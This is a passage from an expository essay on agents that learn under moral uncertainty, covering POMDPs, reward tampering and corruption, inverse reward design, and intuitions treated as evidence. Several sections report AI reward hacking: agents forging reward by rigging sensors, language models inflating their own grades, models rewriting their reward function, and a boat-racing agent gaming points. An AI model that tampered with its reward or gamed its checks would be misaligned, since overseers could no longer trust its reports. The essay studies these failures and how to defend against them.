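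The figures also contain mistakes. The long route's 5.7 is 0.95 × 6, which leaves out the penalty for losing the object. With the penalty, the value is 5.7 − 0.05 × 10 = 5.2. The two values for the short route rest on different assumptions about when the object counts for 10. The −11 equals 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10, so the object counts only if the robot survives. The 6.5 equals 10 − 0.7 × 5, so the object counts even if the robot burns. The reward function lists separate cases and does not specify the reward when two of them apply at once.

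The robot's best choice depends on how the designer resolves this:

| If the robot burns on the short route | Short route, human prefers robot | Short route, human prefers object | Long route | Asking is best if $p$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values as Abel and colleagues print them | −11 | 6.5 | 5.7 | 0.625 to 0.970 |
| The object is safe anyway | −4 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 0.385 to 0.946 |
| The object is not delivered, with no further penalty | −11 | −0.5 | 5.2 | Never |
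| The object burns as well | −18 | −7.5 | 5.2 | Never |

In the last two rows, the long route is better whatever the human prefers, so an answer could not change the robot's choice and has no value.

van Otterlo obtains 5.6 for always taking the long route, 5.625 for always taking the short one and 7.675 for asking. These totals give a fire a probability of 0.5 and match the table's second row. In a footnote, he puts the difference from the original down to a minor difference in interpreting what happens if the robot is damaged. Asking seems to win easily, but most of its lead comes from an unequal comparison. Only the policy that asks takes account of whether there is a fire. A robot that never asked, but took the long route in a fire and the short one otherwise, would score 0.5 × 5.2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7.6. Asking is therefore worth an extra 0.075. Abel and colleagues had left out policies that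 respond to the fire without asking, on the ground that they were uninteresting.

Abel and colleagues are still right, more generally, that a robot with a fixed objective asks a question when the benefit of the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking, and never avoids one to keep its task easy. But the Burning Room does not show that the robot should always ask in a fire. It also concerns one person's preferences, which are easier to ask about than the truth of an ethical theory. Abel and colleagues leave open who should teach an agent whose teachers disagree, and whether an answer from one situation should guide the agent in another.

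### Would the agent experiment on people?

The Bayes-optimal policy is the one with the highest expected score under the agent's current beliefs, including the value of what it will learn. In the promise example, this policy can differ from applying MEC to one case at a time. With a credence of 0.432 in U, the agent kept its promise under MEC because helping would have lost 0.568 − 0.432, or about 0.14, in expectation.

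Now suppose that one more such case will follow and that bystanders react only when the agent breaks a promise. If the agent helps now, breaking its promise, it expects approval with probability 0.516. Approval would raise its credence in U to 0.670, and helping next time would then gain 0.34. After disapproval, it would keep its next promise. The expected gain from learning is 0.516 × 0.34, or about 0.18, which is more than the 0.14 the agent loses by helping now. The Bayes-optimal agent therefore breaks a promise that it thinks it probably ought to keep, because people's reactions will guide its next choice.

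Abel and colleagues claim that their agent would not conduct horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong, because it explores only when exploring doesn't risk a large loss of utility. They infer this from the Burning Room, where asking a question isn't worthwhile if the penalty for asking is large enough. But the penalty there is 0.5 whichever theory is right, while the penalty for experimenting on people depends on whether doing so is wrong, which the agent doesn't know.

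Suppose that each experiment scores −100 if experiments are wrong and 1 if they are permissible, and that the first one reveals which is the case. An agent with credence $w$ that they are wrong, and with an opportunity for $N$ experiments in all, expects

$$-100w + (1-w)N$$

from trying one and continuing if it turns out to be permissible. If $w$ is 0.01, the agent starts as soon as it can run two. At even credences it starts if it can run more than 100. Even at 0.9 it starts if it can run more than 900, because the possible benefits add up while it pays for its mistake only once. Discounting sets a limit on this total, though a patient agent's limit is high.

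The claim therefore holds only if the agent's prior already assigns the experiments enough expected harm to outweigh everything the agent could gain from the result. The agent would also have no reason to hurt someone to learn the truth if it could learn it by asking. If it can learn the truth only through the harmful act itself, it weighs the harm like any other loss of utility, even though the harm may be irreversible.

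### What it takes to compute the policy

Counting the value of future learning makes planning computationally demanding. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 policy trees of one step, 27 of two steps, 2,187 of three steps and more than 14 million of four. Kaelbling and colleagues note that most trees are usually worse than others at every belief, and their algorithm is designed to build only the useful ones. It is often faster than earlier methods but can still take exponential time. Abel and colleagues cite proofs that finding the best policy is intractable for a finite number of steps and that no algorithm can do it in general for an unlimited number. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) raises the further problem of how many training samples a learner needs to get close to its target.

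Practical solvers therefore approximate. The well-known solver POMCP represents the belief by a collection of sampled states and simulates possible futures from them. As *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) explains, the error of such estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations. Parallel computation helps. In *Vectorized Online POMDP Planning* (2025), a new solver given 0.05 seconds to plan each step did better on a large benchmark than an earlier solver, HyP-DESPOT, given one second. On a larger version of the problem, the available code for HyP-DESPOT and two other solvers crashed.

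Abel and colleagues wanted approximate solvers with guaranteed limits on their error, so that the agent would never stray far from the best ethical behaviour. Kim and Kurniawati (2025), in *Partially Observable Reference Policy Programming*, prove such a limit for the scheme behind their solver. The limit depends on the average sampling error, whereas earlier guarantees depended on the largest. They tested the solver on a simulated helicopter emergency in Corsica that takes about 150 planning steps.

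Uncertainty between two ethical theories adds little computation, since a single number describes the agent's belief about them. Most of the difficulty comes from long plans and from ordinary facts that the agent can't see. An error bound measures only how far a policy is from the best one for the designer's model. In the Burning Room, which is small enough to solve by hand, a perfect solver would still have taken the long route or asked first depending on what the designer assumed about the object. Posterior sampling takes less computation because the agent plans as if one theory were certainly true, but it doesn't calculate the value of getting an answer.

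## Rewards that may be false

Abel and colleagues' agent may trust approvals it has faked unless its designer foresees every way it could distort the signal. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) look for a design that needs less foresight to prevent wireheading, which is an agent's tampering with its own reward signal. Their agent has a prior over utility functions and uses the rewards it receives to learn which one is true.

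### When evidence works like a goal

In their model, the agent takes a single action $a$, which leads to a state $s$. A person who has the true utility function $u^*$ sees the state and sends the reward $u^*(s)$. The agent receives

$$r = d_s(u^*(s)),$$

where $d_s$, the delusion function, describes what happens to the reward on the way. In an ordinary state it changes nothing. If the agent has rigged its sensor to report 1, $d_s$ turns every reward into 1.

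The agent has two sets of beliefs. Its world model $B$ gives the probability $B(s \mid a)$ of reaching each state and the probability $B(r \mid s)$ of receiving each reward there, including the effects of any tampering. $C$ contains its credences in the utility functions. The likelihood $C(r \mid s,u)$ is 1 if $u(s) = r$ and 0 otherwise. In the promise example, helping scores 2 under theory U and −1 under theory D, so a single reward of 2 would make the agent certain of U, and a reward of 1.5 would rule out both theories.

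The agent values an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\,\bar u(s,r),$$

where $\bar u(s,r)$ is the average of the utility functions' scores for $s$, weighted by the credences the agent would have after seeing $r$, as Dewey proposed. Yet Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent makes the same choices as an ordinary learner that simply maximises reward. Once it receives $r$ in state $s$, the only utility functions left are those with $u(s) = r$. They all score the state at $r$, so $\bar u(s,r)$ equals $r$ and $V(a)$ is just the expected reward. The agent uses reward as evidence, but it takes every reward at face value, even one that it has forged.

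In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess-playing agent can lose a game or reach a neutral position, which scores 0. It assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores losing at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores losing at 1. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report 1, the forged reward will make the agent certain that losing is good. It therefore values this plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position. Its learning is riggable in the sense that Armstrong and colleagues later defined.

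### A test that tampering fails

Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting the agent's actions. It may take an action only if, in every state the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

The left side is the probability of receiving $r$, and the right side is the probability that $r$ is the state's true utility. If the agent loses and rigs its sensor, it is certain it will receive a reward of 1, but it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the true utility being 1. The test therefore rules the plan out, and the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering.

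Under this restriction, the value of an action reduces to

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\,u(s).$$

This is MEC with the agent's present credences. Losing is now worth −2/3 + 1/3 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position. The agent can still learn, because the test constrains only what it expects before the reward arrives. In a small simulation with 20 states and ten utility functions, an ordinary learner always chose a rigged state with the top reward of 3. Under most settings, the restricted agent could choose only states with accurate sensors.

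Some tampering can pass the test. Suppose the chess agent had a credence of 0.5 in each utility function and could swap its sensor's reports of 1 and −1. After a loss, it would expect each reward with probability 0.5, as its credences require, so the swap would pass. The agent would then become certain of the wrong utility function. Everitt and Hutter say that the swap also passes with credences of 2/3 and 1/3, but by their own formula it fails after a loss. They argue that the agent has no incentive to tamper in ways that pass the test, and that tampering rarely happens by accident.

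The restriction also fails if a candidate function assigns value to the reward signal itself. Such a function fits every reward, honest or forged. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, warn that an agent may conclude that the sending of the reward was what pleased people, and that no observation could refute this conclusion. The designer has to exclude such functions or give them very low prior credence. Everitt and Hutter prove their result only for one action and one reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, later treated tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems and described design principles against each.

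### How much a doubtful approval counts

Everitt and Hutter assume that rewards are accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. But rewards can also be wrong because a bystander makes a mistake or a button breaks, and an agent that accounts for this should give each reward less weight.

Suppose that a bystander approves of helping with probability 0.8 if U is right and 0.2 if D is right. One approval then multiplies the odds on U by 4 and raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.8. Now let there be a 0.3 chance that the "approve" button is stuck and registers approval whatever the bystander thinks. The two likelihoods become

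$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.86 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44.$$

An approval now multiplies the odds by only 0.86/0.44, or about 1.95, and raises the credence to 0.66. A disapproval still favors D by 4 to 1, because a stuck button can't produce one.

Over several approvals, the result depends on whether the fault comes and goes or persists. The table gives the odds on U after an unbroken run of approvals, starting from even odds.

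| Approvals in a row | Sound button | 0.3 chance of a fault at each press | 0.3 chance that the button is stuck throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.8 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 29 | 1.76 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 814 | 1.25 |

If faults occur independently, they only slow the agent's learning. If the button may be stuck throughout, ten approvals are weaker evidence for U than two. Even if U is right, bystanders should disapprove about one time in five, so a long run of unbroken approval mostly suggests a stuck button. After ten approvals, the agent assigns a probability of about 0.89 to the button being stuck.

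Errors that are independent have a similar effect when developers train language models with automatic checkers that accept or reject answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses such training with a checker that makes mistakes, and finds that the outcome depends on

$$J = \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{right}) - \Pr(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

If $J$ is positive, training eliminates wrong answers, and errors mainly affect how long this takes. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors showed the predicted reversal at $J = 0$. A Bayesian agent that knew $J$ was negative could still learn the truth by reading approvals as disapprovals, but it would have to know the error rates. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects rewards using separate rates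 for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. It estimates the second rate during training, with a procedure for appealing against rejections.

### When the agent doesn't know how the channel fails

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study agents that don't know how their rewards go wrong. Their model is an MDP with a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1 in each state and a corruption function $C_s$. The agent observes only

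$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

A sensor fault, a mistaken supervisor or a badly chosen measure of success can corrupt the reward. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

If any true reward and any corruption are possible, the agent can't learn what is good. Every environment with true reward $\dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C_s(x)$ has a counterpart with true reward $1 - \dot R(s)$ and corruption function $C_s(1-x)$. The two reversals cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both. But its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 at every step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

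The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't prevent an agent from doing well on average under its prior. An agent that considers the mirror image very unlikely can still learn from its rewards, but if the mirror image were true, nothing the agent observed could correct its belief.

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely between states and stay in any of them, and that high rewards are common. A Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward can still do almost as badly as possible. After visiting every state, it settles in the one that its prior and observations favour. In some other environment of the same class, it would observe exactly the same rewards, but that state would have the lowest true reward. With 25 states that might be corrupt, its long-run regret in that environment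 is 0.96 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The agent can't detect the mistake from its rewards, because it can learn about a state's reward only while it is in that state, where the reward it observes may be corrupt.

### Judging a case from elsewhere

The agent can do better if it receives feedback about states other than its current one. Suppose there are two states, and at most one is corrupt. The agent observes a reward of 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If each state provides feedback only about itself, the true rewards could be 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If each state instead provides feedback about both, and the feedback agrees, the agent can be sure that the true rewards are 0 and 1, because any other rewards would require both states to be corrupt.

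If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, since the majority of those must be right. Everitt and colleagues also show that a Bayesian agent's average regret then falls to zero over time. They suggest having a supervisor assess situations while the agent is back in the laboratory, or letting the agent learn values from stories, which it can hear almost anywhere. Watching people act is less reliable, because an action mostly informs the agent about states close to the present one.

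An agent that has just broken a promise should therefore ask people who were not at the scene and whom it could not have influenced. But the majority is right only if corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a judgement. If people everywhere misjudge the same kind of case, for instance because they share a prejudice, their agreement does not show that they are right. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational supervisors and biased evaluations require different assumptions.

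When no such feedback is available, they propose choosing at random among all states whose observed reward is above a threshold, a method called quantilisation. If most of these states are good, a random choice will probably avoid the corrupt ones. With the best threshold, and under the easy conditions above, long-run regret per step is at most

$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{q/|S|}\right)^2,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states. If one state in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06.

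They tested the method on a grid of 25 tiles, one of which showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0. One, two or four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. They compared quantilisation with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses actions at random but favours those with higher estimates. The figures are averages over 100 runs of a million steps.

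| Agent | Observed reward, 1 goal | True reward, 1 goal | True reward, 2 goals | True reward, 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.111 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.2 | 0.838 | 0.378 | 0.594 | 0.738 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.5 | 0.943 | 0.133 | 0.621 | 0.666 |
| Quantilisation, threshold 0.8 | 0.979 | 0.049 | 0.504 | 0.765 |

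Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the false tile. Quantilisation did much better with several goals, but its results varied widely from run to run. The formula gives a threshold of 0.8 for this grid, but with a single goal, quantilisation at that threshold earned only 0.049. The formula's conditions don't hold here because most tiles in the grid are poor. Everitt and colleagues did not include their Bayesian agent in these experiments. Unlike posterior sampling, quantilisation draws among options that look good and needs no credences.

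### The designer's instructions as evidence

A designer can also give an agent a false reward by writing the wrong reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a function that would lead to good behaviour in the particular situations they had in mind.

Each reward function is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of grass a robot crosses. Let $w$ be the weights the designer really wants and $\tilde w$ the weights the designer wrote down. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average features of the routes a robot would take if it followed $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The likelihood is

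$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at choosing reward functions. The written weights are therefore likely to the extent that they produce behaviour that scores well under the true ones. An exact posterior would require solving a planning problem for every function the designer might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it. One approximation treats the written function as if it were $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour.

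In the Lavaland test, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and staying off the grass. The training map is 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test map also has 5 per cent lava, which the designer forgot. No training route crosses lava, so its weight in $w$ does not affect the likelihood, and the robot's beliefs about lava stay as they were in the prior. A robot that takes the written reward function literally may treat lava as harmless and drive through it.

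Uncertainty about lava does not make the robot avoid it. If the robot maximises expected reward, it behaves as if the average of its beliefs were the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore draw a set of weights $w_i$ from the posterior and choose the route $\xi$ that does best in the worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \min_i w_i^\top \phi(\xi).$$

Taking the worst case separately at each step was considerably more robust, because no single sample then had to include the worst weight for every kind of terrain. A robot that planned this way entered lava less often than one that followed the written function, including when it had no lava detector and saw each patch of ground only as 50 numbers. The task became much harder for every method when the designer based rewards on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

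Such a planner needs a common zero point for the reward functions. In the promise example, U scores helping at 2 and walking on at 1, while D scores them at −1 and 0. The worst score is −1 for helping and 0 for walking on, so the cautious agent walks on. If both of U's scores were 3 lower, helping would still beat walking on by the same margin under U, but the worst scores would be −1 for helping and −2 for walking on, so the agent would help. MEC gives the same answer either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, and the average features from training worked best, probably because the two maps were similar.

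The same reasoning applies to a designer who writes "keep every promise" after thinking only about lunch appointments. The rule is good evidence of what the designer wants for lunch appointments, but hardly any evidence of what they want when keeping a promise would leave a child to drown. A robot that plans for the worst case would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer further questions. Their method requires a prior that includes a reward function close to the true one, and its simple model of the designer's mistakes does not account for systematic bias.

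### Reward uncertainty in trained models

Many language models learn from a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Too much of this training raises the scores without improving the responses.

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade themselves. On summarisation, when the grade was the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its measured accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an outside score was the reward, its reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Separating the grade from the reward removed only part of the inflation, as the models still overrated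 their summaries by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade affected reward.

In that experiment, the models could forge their reward by writing a high number. Evidence about more deliberate tampering is weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which models that had learned to exploit simpler tasks later rewrote their own reward function. After artificial training, they did so less than 1 per cent of the time, but further training against such behaviour did not eliminate it.

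Several groups now estimate how far a reward model can be trusted. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods, including one that puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of the model's last layer and updates it on people's preferences. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), Duan, Rong and colleagues built a Bayesian reward model to reduce biases such as a preference for long answers. They report that it substantially reduces the problem of scores rising when responses don't improve. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to models that score each step of a solution. In all three, the uncertainty is about how good a response is, and none of the hypotheses is an ethical theory.

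The next step is to decide what to do with an uncertain score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive two opposite answers. If the possible rewards for a response follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the adjusted reward is

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} \quad\text{or}\quad \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

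Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the language model close to its original behaviour. The plus sign comes from a Bayesian calculation in which the probability that a response is optimal grows exponentially with its reward. The minus sign comes from letting an imaginary opponent choose the reward distribution, with a penalty for departing from the model's beliefs. With $\beta = 1$, a response with mean 2.2 and variance 2 scores 3.2 under the plus sign and 1.2 under the minus sign, while a safer one with mean 2.0 and variance 0.2 scores 2.1 and 1.9. The safer response therefore ranks higher only under the minus sign. MEC would ignore the variance and choose the more uncertain response, which has the higher mean.

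To prevent models from exploiting errors in the reward, Hahami and colleagues favour subtracting a penalty based on the reward's variance. Their argument is theoretical, and they note that the penalty helps only if the variance reflects how wrong the reward model is. Reward models that share a flaw can agree on a wrong reward, which keeps the variance low. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when it selects the best of several responses.

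*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces rewards both when the model is uncertain and when people's preferences disagree. In ethical questions, the reduction for disagreement can penalise an act just because it is controversial. If half the bystanders followed U and half followed D, the agent would receive a smaller reward for breaking its promise in order to help two people, even if it were certain how each half would judge the act.

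## Moral intuitions as data

Bayes' theorem changes an agent's credences only if the rival theories give different probabilities to something the agent can observe, and it is hard to see what that could be in ethics. Alice, choosing between a restaurant meal and bed nets, could know every relevant fact and still not know what she ought to do. LessWrong's article on moral uncertainty likewise concludes that such uncertainty would remain even with complete information about the world.

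In the online encyclopedia Arbital's entry on moral uncertainty, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that such uncertainty functions as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. They imagine an agent whose true utility function depends on how a fair quantum coin landed inside a sealed box before explosives destroyed the box. If the agent thinks it can never find out, it has no reason to investigate and will act as if it were certain of a single utility function, an even mixture of the two possible ones. By contrast, an agent whose utility for cake depends on whether Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy has a reason to study history.

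The first agent may still choose sensibly, because MEC also maximises a mixture. But it would assign no value to moral advice, and its credences would serve as fixed weights for trading off the theories. An agent meant to learn ethics needs observations that the theories predict differently. Moral intuitions, the immediate sense that an act is right or wrong, are one candidate.

### Fitting a curve to intuitions

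Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, treats intuitions as a scientist treats measurements. Given noisy data points, a scientist can always find a complicated curve that passes through every one, but it will usually predict new points worse than a simpler curve that misses most of them slightly. A Bayesian scientist therefore considers hypotheses about the true relationship together with hypotheses about the error process, which is whatever makes the observed values differ from the true ones. Beckstead says this analysis applies to ethics literally, not just as an analogy. Moral theories take the place of the curves, and biases are part of the error process.

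He thinks the errors are widespread and hard to detect. Past societies accepted practices that now seem morally absurd, experiments show that irrelevant factors influence moral judgements, and philosophers have found deep inconsistencies among common moral convictions. He would therefore give less weight to a theory's fit with intuition and more to prior hunches and perhaps simplicity. He also would not reject a theory over a few counterexamples.

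A higher error rate makes each intuition count for less, as with doubtful approvals. The error rate can't be zero, because people's contradictory intuitions would then together rule out every consistent theory.

### Fixed weights

Beckstead considers direct Bayesian updating on such data impractical. In their draft paper *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, Hänni and Popper (2023) ask whether a rational agent would have to do something equivalent. They begin with an agent that isn't learning, then take a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved about groups of people in 1955 and apply it to moral theories.

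The theorem requires each theory to rank lotteries over outcomes consistently enough that the expected value of some choiceworthiness function $u_i$ represents its ranking. The agent's own ranking must meet the same standard, with a function $U$. Finally, whenever every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, the agent must do so too. It follows that

$$U = c_0 + \sum_i c_i u_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0.$$

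The agent must therefore use the same weights $c_i$ in all its choices. MEC does this, using the credences as weights. My Favourite Theory gives the favourite a weight of 1 and the other theories 0, so it also meets the requirement as long as the favourite doesn't change.

Harsanyi's theorem determines neither the weights nor the common scale that MEC needs. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by 10 leaves its ranking of lotteries unchanged, so a high weight could reflect either high credence in the theory or the scale chosen for its scores. Hänni and Popper also acknowledge that their approach has difficulty with theories that only rank options.

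### Weights that follow predictions

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to outcomes. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights can fail without this assumption. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green. If the robot splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

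A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this bet, because its choice doesn't depend on the colour. It gives Bob the whole cake if Alice's weight is below 1/3, splits the cake if her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if her weight is above 2/3.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, describe the policies that avoid this failure. They call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy has a higher expected score for both owners, when each owner calculates the expectation from their own beliefs. This holds if and only if there are starting weights $w_i$, none negative and adding up to 1, such that after every history $h$ the agent's choice $\alpha$ maximises

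$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(o \mid a)\,\mathbb{E}_i[U_i \mid h, \alpha].$$

Here $P_i(o \mid a)$ is the probability that owner $i$ assigned to the observations so far, given the agent's actions. If the starting weights are equal and the cake turns out to be red, Alice's share of the total weight rises to 0.9, so the robot gives her the whole cake.

The proof uses a hypothetical coin toss that decides, with probabilities $w_i$, which owner's beliefs about the world are true. The expected score in this combined problem equals the weighted sum of the owners' expected scores, and the shifting weights are the posterior probabilities of the toss's possible outcomes. The agent therefore behaves as if one of the utility functions were correct and it were learning which, much like the POMDP agent of Abel and colleagues.

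Desai and colleagues tested this on a simulated frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move succeeds. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five fails. The agent set out for goal 2, but after eight successful moves in a row it turned towards goal 1. Under the second owner's beliefs, such a run had a probability of 0.17, so the run multiplied the first owner's weight relative to the second's by about six. When the ice was slippery, the first move failed and the first owner's weight fell to zero.

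This can seem unfair between people, since Alice gets the cake for guessing its colour. Both owners accept the bet only because their predictions conflict, and one of them will end up with nothing. The complaint is weaker for ethical theories, because a theory that turns out to be false has not been deprived of anything. But the weights should then depend only on predictions that bear on ethics, and not, for example, on how well a theory's supporters forecast the weather.

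### Intuition as a measuring device

Hänni and Popper therefore assume that the theories agree on all empirical matters, including the effects of every action. The theories differ in how they score outcomes and in what they predict about the agent's moral intuitions. Each state of the world contains moral facts, which nothing can change. The agent can contemplate a moral proposition, such as "animal suffering matters", and then has an intuition that it is true or false. The moral facts and any systematic faults in the agent's moral sense together determine this intuition. The theories can differ in their assumptions about those faults.

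A moral realist can treat the moral facts as objective, while an antirealist can treat them as the values a person would hold on reflection.

Since the theories agree on everything empirical, that part of the history has the same probability under all of them and drops out of the comparison. Hänni and Popper's theorem states that a policy is Pareto optimal for the theories if and only if there are starting weights $w_i$, as before, such that after every history the agent's choice maximises

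$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(b_1,\dots,b_r)\,\mathbb{E}_i[u_i \mid h, \alpha].$$

Here $b_1,\dots,b_r$ are the intuitions the agent has had so far, and $P_i(b_1,\dots,b_r)$ is the probability that theory $i$ gave them. If the starting weights are the agent's prior credences, this is MEC with Bayesian updating. The proof relies on an intuition being independent of earlier empirical observations, and the note on why this holds in the draft's appendix is still unfinished.

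In this model, only the agent's own intuitions are evidence about the moral facts. Every theory assigns the same probability to a bystander pressing "approve", as it does to any ordinary event, so the approval doesn't change the agent's credences in the theories. For the agent to learn from approvals, its designer would have to model the bystander's moral sense as another source of evidence, with its own errors.

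### An intuition about meat

Hänni and Popper use the example of a person deciding whether to eat meat. Theory A counts animal welfare as much as human welfare, and theory H doesn't count it at all. Eating the meat benefits the diner by 10 and harms the animal by 100, so it scores −90 under A and 10 under H. A vegetarian meal scores 0 under both. If the diner has a credence of 0.2 in A and 0.8 in H, eating meat has an expected score of 0.2 × (−90) + 0.8 × 10 = −10. Under MEC, she should abstain, even though she thinks eating meat is probably fine. She should eat it only if her credence in A is below 0.1.

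Suppose that both theories allow a 10 per cent chance that an intuition is mistaken. The diner considers whether animals matter, and it seems to her that they don't. Her credence in A falls to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.02}{0.74} \approx 0.027.$$

Eating meat now has an expected score of about 7.3, so a single intuition has reversed the decision. The opposite intuition would have raised her credence in A to 0.692 and lowered the score to about −59.

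As Hänni and Popper point out, the theories may also differ on how reliable intuitions are. If the chance of error under H were only 1 per cent, an intuition that animals matter would raise the credence in A to 0.957, because that intuition would be very unlikely if H were true. A version of H with a high error rate would lose less credence from contrary intuitions but also gain less from favourable ones.

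### What this implies for acting by lot

The expected total of a lottery between two actions is the average of their totals, weighted by the probability of each action, so a lottery can maximise the sum in the theorem only if the two actions tie. For a single meal with no intuition to consult, some starting weights always produce a tie, in this case 0.1 for A and 0.9 for H. But the same starting weights have to account for everything the agent does after every possible history, and usually no starting weights can do this for posterior sampling.

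Suppose the diner consults her intuition once and then chooses one meal by posterior sampling. She eats meat with probability 0.973 if it seems to her that animals don't matter, and 0.308 if it seems that they do. The table compares this policy with some others. The scores under each theory use that theory's prediction of what the intuition will be.

| Policy | Expected score under A | Expected score under H | Average, weighted 0.2 and 0.8 |
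|---|---|---|---|
| Never eat meat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always eat meat | −90 | 10 | −10 |
| Eat meat only if animals seem not to matter | −9 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Posterior sampling | −33.7 | 9.06 | 0.5 |
| Eat meat if animals seem not to matter, and one time in ten if they seem to matter | −17.1 | 9.1 | 3.9 |

The last policy scores higher than posterior sampling under both theories, so posterior sampling is not Pareto optimal. The last policy uses a lottery after only one of the two intuitions, while posterior sampling uses one after both. No single starting weight on A makes the options tie after both intuitions, because the weight would have to be 0.5 when animals seem not to matter and about 0.012 when they seem to matter. Drawing one theory from the prior before any intuition and keeping to it does worse still, scoring −72 under A and 8 under H. Following the intuition scores higher under both.

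Hänni and Popper raise similar objections to two other methods. One is a version of My Favourite Theory in which the favourite changes as intuitions come in. While the first theory is ahead, the agent ignores the second, even in choices where the stakes are high under the second theory and very low under the first. When the favourite changes, the agent makes the opposite mistake. It would do better by both theories if it followed each one in the choices where that theory's stakes were high.

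The other method, Nash bargaining, raises each theory's gain over some fallback to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, then chooses the option with the largest product of the results. Suppose the agent has equal credence in two theories and faces two choices. In the first, one theory strongly favours one option and the other slightly favours the alternative. In the second, the roles are reversed. If the agent treats the choices separately, Nash bargaining recommends a fair coin toss for each, but taking the strongly favoured option both times would score higher on both theories.

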